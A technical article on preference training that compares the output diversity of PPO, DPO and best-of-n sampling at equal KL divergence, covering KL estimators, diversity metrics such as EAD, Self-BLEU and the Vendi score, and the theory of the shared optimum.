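# Output Diversity of PPO, Direct Preference Optimization and Best-of-n Sampling at Equal KL Divergence

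## The methods, the KL measure and the measures of diversity

In preference training, developers adjust an already fluent language model towards outputs that people prefer. Two common methods are proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. A third option, best-of-n sampling, leaves the model unchanged and picks the best of several outputs. Researchers often rank these methods by how much reward each gains for a given Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the outputs have moved from those of the starting model. This ranking does not show how varied the outputs are.

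Two models can have the same reward and the same KL but differ in diversity, as an invented example shows. Given the prompt "write a story about a lighthouse", a model before preference training produces a certain shipwreck story 10 per cent of the time, ten other good stories 1 per cent of the time each, and poor stories the remaining 80 per cent. Every good story earns a reward of 1. Suppose training could yield either a narrow model, which always produces the shipwreck story, or a broad model, which picks evenly among the ten others. Both earn the full reward, and both make each story they produce ten times as likely as it was before training. Both therefore have a KL equal to the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). They occupy the same point on a plot of reward against KL. But if a user asks for a second story, the broad model gives a different one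 90 per cent of the time, while the narrow model always repeats the first.

Earlier work held that staying close to the starting model protects variety. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote that the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading probability out. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, credited it with maintaining diversity and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers. The lighthouse case shows that the penalty still leaves room for diversity to change, and different training methods could use that room differently. This doesn't refute either paper, since some penalty may well be better than none.

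### From preferences to a trained model

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on demonstrations of the task. The result, the supervised fine-tuned model, usually serves as the reference model, the fixed point for all later measurements of KL. They then sample pairs of outputs from it, ask people which output in each pair is better, and fit a reward model: a network that maps a prompt x and an output y to one number, r(x, y). The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73 per cent chance. The last stage looks for the model π that maximises

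$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

averaged over prompts. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference model π_ref. Nobody can find the exact maximum by going through all possible outputs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly classes PPO as one approximate optimiser of this objective.

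In each round of PPO, the current model generates a batch of outputs. Ziegler and colleagues used batches of 512 or 1,024, and two million outputs in all. The reward model scores each output, and the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which lowers the score of an output that has become more likely than it was under the reference model. A value network predicts the score, and the advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. The update raises the probability of the tokens (words or word fragments) in outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. To keep each update small, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability at the start of the round. The updated model generates the next batch, which makes PPO an online method.

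Clipping keeps the model close to its own recent version, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the reference model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note that clipping also indirectly slows the drift from the reference model, and they ran most of their PPO experiments with β set to zero. "PPO" in a paper's legend can therefore mean training with no explicit KL penalty.

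Recent work often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a value network. As formulated in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt. It computes each output's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the output's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

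DPO does without the separate reward model and the sampling. The objective above has a known best solution for any reward, so one can turn the relation round and write the reward as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, because only reward gaps matter there. What remains is a loss on pairs of a preferred output y_w and a rejected output y_l:

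$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Each training step takes a batch of pairs, computes the probability of both outputs under both models, and changes the weights so that the preferred output becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get more weight. A small β tends to produce large changes in the output probabilities, because the loss falls slowly as they shift. For example, if β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of y_w and halved that of y_l, the term inside σ is only 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. For that term to reach 1, the odds between the two outputs have to shift by a factor of e¹⁰, about 22,000.

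DPO is usually trained offline on a fixed dataset of preference pairs, and its loss doesn't use new samples from the model. Ideally, the outputs in each pair are sampled from the reference model. When the model that produced the pairs isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues create a reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred outputs, to reduce the mismatch between the reference model and the data.

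Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the reference model, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization (2023)* classes it as an inference-time method because it changes no weights and repeats all its computation for every query. A closed-form formula gives its KL divergence from n alone. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, 1,000 samples gave a KL of about 6 nats and 60,000 gave about 10. Measuring diversity across 16 best-of-16 answers requires 256 samples per prompt.

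### Measuring KL and drawing a frontier

The KL in these comparisons is the reverse KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Reverse KL averages over the outputs of the trained model, while forward KL averages over those of the reference model. The choice matters for variety because both lighthouse models have dropped stories that the reference model sometimes produced. These missing stories make forward KL infinite but add nothing to reverse KL.

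Since a language model has no finite list of possible outputs, researchers estimate KL from samples. The usual method, shown in the code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, is to generate outputs with the trained model, compute the log probability of each token under both models, and sum the differences over each output. The mean of these sums over many outputs estimates KL. The sum for a single output can be negative, even though KL itself never is. If the trained model gives two outputs probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference model gives each 0.5, the true KL is 0.19 nats, but one sample yields either 0.47 or −0.92.

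A popular fix, due to the PPO co-inventor John Schulman, adds π_ref/π − 1 to each term of the plain average, so that no term is negative. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) tested it on GPT-2 after DPO training to produce positive film reviews. With one sample per prompt, the plain average gave a KL of 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.16, while Schulman's version gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Schulman's version did worse because some rare outputs, such as negative reviews, were far more likely under the reference model, which made the added ratio very large. The paper's own estimator computes the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled output and sums the results. It gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Two laboratories using different estimators can therefore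 disagree by half a nat about the same model, so the reliability of an "equal KL" comparison depends on the estimator used.

One draws a reward–KL frontier by training a method many times at different settings, measuring reward and KL at many checkpoints, and tracing the highest reward at each KL. Rafailov and colleagues did this for film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They trained PPO with KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats and DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. Including the other baselines, they did 22 runs and evaluated each every 100 steps until it converged.

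Such a curve reflects the implementation as well as the method. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of two ways of estimating the KL gradient, keeping the reinforcement learning algorithm and the range of β the same. The lower-variance estimator produced 76 per cent of the points on the joint frontier, and 95 per cent of those below a KL of 5. Gao and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across different algorithms. They point out that a model can change in ways that raise KL without affecting reward, and that a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They were concerned with reward, but the argument also applies to diversity, because models with the same KL can have changed in quite different ways.

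Giving two methods the same β does not ensure that they reach the same KL. Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. To correct this, they used a controller that changes β by at most 2 per cent per update, raising it when the measured KL is above a target and lowering it when the KL is below. The scale of the reward also matters, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the objective's optimum as halving β.

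The link between β and KL is even looser across methods. In PPO, β weights the KL penalty on outputs that the model has just produced, while in DPO it multiplies log ratios for outputs in a dataset. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes at seven values of β with DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same log ratios. At the same β, IPO generally ended at lower KL than DPO, and the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher KL than the larger ones. KL also kept rising within a single pass through the data. Comparing methods at equal KL therefore requires measuring KL on each finished checkpoint.

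Output length complicates the measurement of KL. The log probability of an output is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so KL adds up along the output. If the next-token distribution differs from the reference by 0.05 nats at every position, the KL is 5 nats for 100-token answers and 10 nats for 200-token answers. Entropy, the average negative log probability that a model gives its own outputs, accumulates in the same way. A model that has only learned to write longer answers can therefore look both further from the reference and more diverse. Dividing by length removes the accumulation but gives a different quantity, so a per-token KL from one paper can't be compared with a whole-output KL from another. Length is a confounder for DPO in practice. When the 2024 scaling-law study regressed the log ratio on output length, length explained more of the ratio in the smallest model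 than in the larger ones, and more at small KL than at large KL.

### Measures of diversity

Entropy is the most direct measure of spread. The narrow lighthouse model has an entropy of zero, and the broad one an entropy of log 10, about 2.3 nats. But entropy takes no account of meaning. A model that produced the shipwreck story in ten equally likely paraphrases would also score 2.3. The other common measures work on sets of sampled texts, and three sentences are enough to tell them apart:

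- "The storm sank the boat."
- "A gale sent the vessel under."
- "The storm spared the boat."

*Distinct n-grams* is the number of different runs of n words in a set, as a share of all its runs. For single words, the sank/spared pair has 5 different words out of 10, and the storm/gale pair has 9 out of 11. Longer texts repeat more words, so the raw share falls with length. The expectation-adjusted version (EAD) therefore divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same number of random draws from a vocabulary of size V. If V is 1,000, ten draws give about 10 different words and a thousand draws give about 632. A set with 316 different words in 1,000 therefore scores about 0.5, the same as a set with 5 in 10, although its raw share is only 0.32. Studies usually average EAD over runs of one to five words.

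*Self-BLEU* uses a score from machine translation that measures how many of a text's n-grams recur in a reference text. Each output is scored against the others and the scores are averaged, so a high score means low diversity. Four of the five words in "The storm sank the boat" recur in the "spared" sentence and only one in the "gale" sentence. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) report in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that earlier work on preference training relied on Self-BLEU. They chose other measures that researchers had checked against human judgements of diversity.

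Self-BLEU and EAD both give the storm/gale pair the higher diversity score, though its two sentences report the same event. *Sentence-BERT distance* is meant to measure differences in meaning. A network turns each output into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs. Three outputs with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 score 0.4. The storm and gale sentences should have similar vectors, but so may the "sank" and "spared" sentences, since such vectors often capture a sentence's topic better than its factual content. Nonsense can also raise the score, so some studies count only outputs above a quality threshold and call the result effective semantic diversity.

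*NLI diversity* detects the difference between "sank" and "spared". It uses a natural language inference classifier, which estimates whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. The score is one minus the average of P(entailment) − P(contradiction). A pair with entailment at 0.9 and contradiction at 0.02 scores 0.12, and a pair with those probabilities swapped scores 1.88. Neutral pairs score about 1. A high score can reflect errors, since ten summaries of one article that contradict each other count as diverse even though most of them are wrong.

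The *Vendi score* uses the similarities among outputs to estimate how many distinct outputs a set contains. It takes the matrix of pairwise similarities among K outputs, divides it by K, and returns the exponential of the entropy of its eigenvalues. Sixteen identical outputs score 1, and sixteen wholly dissimilar ones score 16. Two groups of eight, identical within each group and dissimilar between them, score 2. The Sentence-BERT distance for this last set is 0.53, and a reader could not tell from that figure that the set contains only two distinct stories.

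The choice of diversity measure can reverse a finding. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, a family of open models with released checkpoints for each training stage. On creative-writing prompts, the word-based measure, EAD, rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final "Think" model, while the meaning-based measure, Sentence-BERT distance, fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model varied its phrasing more but told much more similar stories.

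### Several outputs to one prompt, or one output to each of many

Each text-based measure needs a set of outputs, which can be collected in two ways. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 outputs for each of 500 prompts. For per-input diversity, they scored each set of 16 and averaged the 500 results. For across-input diversity, they took one output per prompt and scored the 500 outputs together. A model that always writes the same story for a given prompt, but a different story for each prompt, has no per-input diversity but high across-input diversity.

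When diversity collapses across inputs, a model responds to different inputs in the same style. In the domain-shift study, Karouzos and colleagues used DPO to train a model on preference pairs whose preferred answers came from a larger model. It summarised unrelated news articles, on food fads, a Greek island and football refereeing, with the same opening, "The article discusses". A user who read only one summary would not notice the repetition. Stock phrases of this kind appeared in about 10 per cent of its summaries, compared with 0.2 per cent for models trained on the original data.

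Sampling temperature affects all of these scores. Temperature T divides the model's raw token scores before they become probabilities, so values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At T = 0.5, a choice between two tokens at 0.8 and 0.2 becomes one at 0.94 and 0.06. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity at temperature 1. The Olmo study used 0.6 for every model, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. Absolute diversity scores from the two studies are therefore not comparable. Ziegler and colleagues built a temperature of 0.7 into their reference model for the text-continuation tasks, so its distribution at temperature 1 was already sharper than the original model's.

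Temperature also affects quality, more for some methods than for others. In the DPO paper's experiments on summarizing Reddit posts, the win rate against human-written summaries at temperature 0 was about 61 per cent for DPO and 57 per cent for PPO, but at high temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the untuned model. Temperature changes KL too, because a model sampled at 0.6 has a different output distribution from the same model sampled at 1. If a study measures KL at one temperature and diversity at another, the two numbers describe different distributions.

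## What the mathematics says about diversity at equal KL

The objective behind PPO and DPO has one best solution for a given reward and β. If both methods reached it with the same reward, they would have the same distribution of outputs at equal KL, and therefore the same diversity on every measure. Any difference between them must come from failing to reach that solution or from learning different rewards.

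### The shared optimum

For each prompt, the best solution multiplies the reference probability of every output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When β is 0.5 and one output scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e², about 7.4. Halving β squares that factor.

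Putting DPO's expression for the reward, r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z, into the objective gives, for any model π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The term β log Z is the same for every model, and KL(π‖π\*) is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise. So only π\* achieves the maximum score, and any other model scores β KL(π‖π\*) less. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) likewise treats this kind of training as minimising the reverse KL to a target distribution. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the training as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

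PPO moves the policy π towards π\* by sampling. DPO fits an implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), to preference data. If the data contains unlimited comparisons covering all outputs, and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the DPO loss is lowest when the differences in implicit reward between outputs equal the true differences. π then equals π\*, the same target as PPO's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent almost any reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the DPO loss and doesn't affect the optimum.

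The two methods don't need the same β for this. If some outputs have higher rewards than others, the KL of π\* rises steadily as β falls, so each KL corresponds to a single β. Rescaling all the rewards changes the β that gives a particular KL, but not the optimum at that KL.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) extends this to models that come close to the optimum. If a model stays within a KL budget and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible under that budget, its KL from the optimum is at most ε/β, where β is the value corresponding to the budget. With β at 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.01, the bound is 0.1 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can then differ by at most about 22 percentage points between the model and the optimum. With the same β, a shortfall of 0.5 gives a bound of 5 nats, which hardly restricts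 the model.

If one method earns clearly higher reward than another at the same KL, the lower-reward method can't be at the optimum, so the guarantee of equal diversity doesn't apply to it. We can't tell from the reward ranking whether that method has higher or lower diversity than the other.

The two lighthouse models both earn the full reward at a KL of 2.3 nats. This doesn't contradict the uniqueness result, because the full reward requires less KL than that. The way to earn it with the least KL is to drop the poor stories and keep the good ones in their original proportions, with the shipwreck at 50 per cent and the ten others at 5 per cent each. This gives a KL of log 5, or 1.6 nats. Above that, more KL adds no reward, and many different models earn the same maximum.

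The objective also does not determine diversity when developers set β to zero, as Gao and colleagues did in most of their PPO runs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Diverse Preference Optimization* that without a KL term, putting all probability on one of several equally good outputs is optimal. Spreading it evenly among them is also optimal. Diversity in such runs therefore depends on the starting point, the updates and the stopping time.

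### Entropy at equal KL

Trained models miss the optimum for various reasons, among them the data they learn from, so it helps to know what equal KL implies without assuming optimality. Writing out the definition of KL gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

The first term on the right is minus the entropy of π. Rearranging,

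$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term here, a cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the trained model's outputs are, on average, under the reference model. If two trained models have the same KL, their entropies differ by exactly as much as their cross-entropies. The model with higher entropy therefore produces outputs that are, on average, less likely under the reference model.

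Suppose that for some prompt the reference model gives one answer a probability of 1/2 and eight others 1/16 each, and that all nine earn the same reward. One policy always gives the first answer, and a second picks evenly among the other eight. Each policy doubles the probability of the answers it produces, so each has a KL of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The average negative log probability of a policy's answers under the reference model is ln 2 for the first policy and ln 16 for the second. Subtracting the KL gives entropies of 0 and ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The reference model's entropy is 1.73 nats, so at the same KL the first policy has lost all diversity while the second is more diverse than the reference model.

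The identity also qualifies the claim by Ziegler and colleagues that the KL penalty acts as an entropy bonus. The penalty does include an entropy bonus, but it also penalizes outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. In this example the two parts offset each other exactly, because the second policy's entropy is 2.08 nats higher and its penalty for unlikely outputs is also 2.08 nats higher.

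What would stop methods from diverging in this way? Suppose a method changes the probability of an output only according to its reward, so that π(y) = π_ref(y)·w(r(y)) for some function w. The shared optimum has this form, with w = exp(r/β)/Z. Suppose also that, among samples from the reference model, reward is statistically independent of log probability. The cross-entropy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w(r)\cdot(-\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w(r)]\cdot H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

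because w has to average 1 for the new probabilities to add up. Putting this into the identity gives

$$H(\pi) = H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Entropy falls by exactly the KL, whatever the method or the shape of w. For example, suppose the reference model gives answers A and B probability 3/8 each and C and D 1/8 each, and only A and C are right. Keeping only the right answers in their original proportions gives A probability 3/4 and C 1/4. The KL is 0.69 nats, and the entropy also falls by 0.69 nats, from 1.26 to 0.56.

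The first condition fails in the example with nine answers, because all nine earn the same reward but each policy raises the probability of some and drops others. Such unequal changes to equally rewarded outputs are one way two methods can differ in entropy at equal KL.

The second condition is unlikely to hold exactly in practice. If the reward model gives higher scores to safe, typical phrasing, training shifts probability towards outputs that were already likely under the reference model, and entropy falls by more than the KL; if it gives higher scores to unusual outputs, entropy falls by less than the KL. A reward model that scores long answers higher also makes the fall look smaller, because total entropy grows with length.

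The effect of losing entropy depends on where the loss falls. A 200-token story might have an entropy of 200 nats, most of it in the wording. An even choice among a thousand plots contributes only 6.9 nats, so a loss of 10 nats could remove all variety of plot while leaving 95 per cent of the total entropy. Two methods with equal entropy can therefore differ in semantic diversity, unless they reach the same optimum.

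### Best-of-n sampling

The KL formula for best-of-n follows from how the winning output ranks. For a given prompt, let u be the share of the reference model's outputs that score below a given output. If there are no ties and no single output has an appreciable probability, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The density of the winner's rank is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the ratio π/π_ref. Averaging its logarithm over the winners gives

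$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

since log u averages −1/n among the winners. The formula gives 0.636 nats for n = 4, 1.835 for n = 16 and 3.175 for n = 64. Every further doubling of n adds only about 0.69 nats, which is why Gao and colleagues needed some 60,000 samples to reach 10.

Many papers used this formula as if it were exact for any model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. Their simplest counterexample is a model that produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, with 1 earning the higher reward. At most, best-of-n always returns 1, so its KL never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.835 nats at n = 16 and grows without limit as n increases.

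Beirami and colleagues also show that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. For n = 16 and outputs no more likely than one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats. Essays and stories usually meet this condition, but short factual answers do not. In tests with Gemma 9B, an open model, the formula was already quite inaccurate at n ≈ 20 for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?". For such cases, they propose an estimator that uses the selected output's probability under the reference model.

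Overstating the KL of best-of-n puts it too far to the right on a plot of reward against KL, so its reward curve looks no better than it really is. In diversity comparisons, the same error tends to favor best-of-n. For example, a best-of-16 sampler with a true KL of 0.7 nats would be compared with trained models at 1.8 nats, and would probably look more varied partly because it had moved less from the reference model.

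Best-of-n reweights outputs by their rank, u, while the shared optimum reweights them by reward. Since the best-of-n weight uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n−1) log u), best-of-n is exactly the optimum for a different reward, log u, with β = 1/(n−1). Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, likewise find that best-of-n is essentially equivalent to what reinforcement learning would learn after a particular monotone transformation of the reward.

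How much is lost by using ranks depends on what one wants to maximise. If it is the win rate, the chance of beating a random output from the reference model, best-of-16 scores 16/17, or 94.12 per cent, while the best possible policy at the same KL scores 94.13 per cent. A result from Yang and colleagues implies that the two distributions are only about 0.002 nats apart, so their diversity should be almost the same.

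Best-of-n does less well when the aim is average reward. If the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution, then at 1.835 nats the optimum raises the average by 1.92 standard deviations and best-of-16 raises it by 1.77. The two distributions are about 0.29 nats apart, and the rewards of the best-of-16 outputs are about half as spread out as those of the optimum. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds more generally that best-of-n is close to optimal for win rate, but not for expected reward.

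Yang and colleagues also prove a form of equivalence for very long outputs, assuming that the model picks each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens. The KL between best-of-n and the optimum, divided by length, then goes to zero as outputs get longer, provided n grows exponentially with length. Real language models satisfy neither assumption, and the total KL between the two can stay large even if the KL per token vanishes. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the question for Markov chains, in which each token depends on earlier ones. In simulations by Yang and colleagues with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the KL between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten possible outputs, it could approach 0.5 nats.

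When there are few possible outputs, two policies can therefore have similar win rates at equal KL but differ in diversity. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three outputs, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-n has almost the same curve of win rate against KL as the optimal policy, which has the highest possible win rate at each KL, but their output distributions are quite different. At n = 4, where the KL is 0.45 nats, best-of-n produces the three outputs 1, 65 and 34 per cent of the time, while the optimal policy produces them 4, 55 and 41 per cent of the time. The optimal policy has a slightly higher win rate (72.4 against 71.7 per cent) and is also slightly more varied, with an entropy of 0.82 nats against 0.69.

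For long texts, this suggests that best-of-n loses about as much entropy as an ideally trained model with the same average KL. If reward is independent of reference log probability, the entropy loss equals the KL for both, even where weighting answers by rank differs from weighting them by reward. The loss can still be spread differently across prompts. Best-of-16 has a KL of about 1.8 nats on every prompt with many possible answers. With a single β, the ideal model has a higher KL on prompts where rewards vary more. If rewards are normally distributed, tripling their standard deviation multiplies the KL by nine. At equal average KL, an ideal PPO or DPO model would therefore keep more variety than best-of-n on some prompts and less on others.

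### Majority preferences and the narrow optimum

Even if PPO and DPO share an optimum, that optimum may have little diversity. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, make this argument for outputs on which people disagree. Their Proposition 3.1 says that if a share p of raters prefers output y to output y′, the optimal policy for both methods satisfies

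$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, p^{1/\beta}$$

In the proof, a reward model fitted to these raters learns a reward gap of log(p/(1−p)), the only gap that reproduces their choices. The shared optimum divides this gap by β and exponentiates it, which raises the odds p/(1−p) to the power 1/β.

They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power lies between 10 and 100. Suppose 80 per cent of raters prefer y, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that finds both outputs equally likely, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, and the model produces y 99.9999 per cent of the time. A 55–45 split among raters becomes an 88–12 split in the model's outputs. In their introduction, they imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, with four options favoured by 55, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of people. Under their multi-option version of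 the result, a model trained from a neutral reference at the same β chooses the first option 99.996 per cent of the time.

Slocum and colleagues also apply the argument to style, suggesting that the optimal policy will pick one of two synonyms nearly every time even when people barely care which one a text uses. Whether it does depends heavily on β. A 52–48 preference becomes 69–31 at β = 0.1 and 99.97–0.03 at β = 0.01. When people are truly indifferent, the reward gap is zero and the policy keeps the reference model's proportions at any β.

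The proposition fixes β, whereas a comparison at equal KL limits how much of this narrowing can happen. If a model always picks the same one of two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model, that choice adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to its KL. A model at 10 nats could therefore fix at most about 14 such independent choices in each answer. Fixing more would push its measured KL above 10 nats. The argument gives a reason to expect both methods to lose diversity, but not to expect PPO to lose more than DPO.

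Some of this sharpening may not be a fault. Raters in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, disagree 37 per cent of the time, and Slocum and colleagues accept that much of this is probably noise. Where the disagreement is noise, exaggerating the majority preference works like taking a vote. If 80 per cent of raters choose the correct answer, few users would want the wrong one a fifth of the time. On contested political questions, however, the same sharpening removes views that a fifth of people hold. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that as the KL penalty weakens, the optimum turns slight majorities into strong preferences.

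Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty because it ties together the two parts of the entropy identity. Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy bonus a weight of α and keeps β as the weight on the cross-entropy. The optimum becomes

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, \exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 1, the odds between two outputs match the raters' odds, apart from the influence of the reference model. Raising α above β flattens the distribution over whole outputs, whereas ordinary sampling temperature flattens it token by token. The reported trade-offs between diversity and quality are better than those DPO achieves with a higher temperature.

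*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising expected reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, since the optimum gives some probability to every output that the reference model can produce. That is true, but the guarantee is weak, because a probability of one in a million satisfies it. These papers disagree with Slocum and colleagues less than they seem to. Removing the penalty would make collapse worse, and Slocum and colleagues want to give its entropy term more weight.

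### The dispute over mode-seeking

A common explanation for lost diversity is that reverse KL is "mode-seeking". *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) gives the textbook version. Suppose we fit a single-peaked curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both, even if that puts a lot of probability in the empty space between them. Minimising reverse KL keeps probability out of that space, so the curve may cover only one peak.

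Many researchers apply this picture to language models. Slocum and colleagues say that divergences close to reverse KL destroy diversity, while those close to forward KL preserve it. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to imitate best-of-n and mixes forward and reverse KL to balance mode-covering against mode-seeking.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute that reverse KL as such causes the collapse. The textbook result depends on an approximating curve too simple to match its target. A language model is flexible enough to represent many peaks, and for a flexible model both directions of KL are lowest when it matches the target exactly. What matters is then whether the target, π\*, has many peaks. The formula for the optimum gives the answer for any two outputs:

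$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two outputs are equally likely under the reference model, their relative probability at a given β depends only on the gap in their rewards. With β at 0.001, a value the paper calls common, a gap of 0.1 makes the higher-reward output e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely. Almost any variation in reward then produces a distribution with a single peak.

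If both outputs earn the same reward, the second term vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model. This is usual in mathematics, where every correct answer earns a reward of 1. A correct solution that was 15 times rarer than another before training is still 15 times rarer at the optimum, for any β.

When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, β determines which output is more likely. In one of the paper's simulations, a common output earned a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one 1.0, with log probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference model. The two should be equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As expected, the common output was more likely at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10. The optimum therefore had two substantial peaks only in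 a fairly narrow range of β.

A forward KL penalty changes the formula for the optimum but doesn't remove the problem. The new target is β·π_ref/(Λ − r), where Λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward when β is small. Like the reverse-KL optimum, it can concentrate on one peak, and it keeps the reference model's probability ratio between outputs with equal rewards. In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, GX-Chen and colleagues add that the objective causes this collapse regardless of which algorithm optimises it. On that view, replacing PPO with DPO would not help if the reward and the KL were the same.

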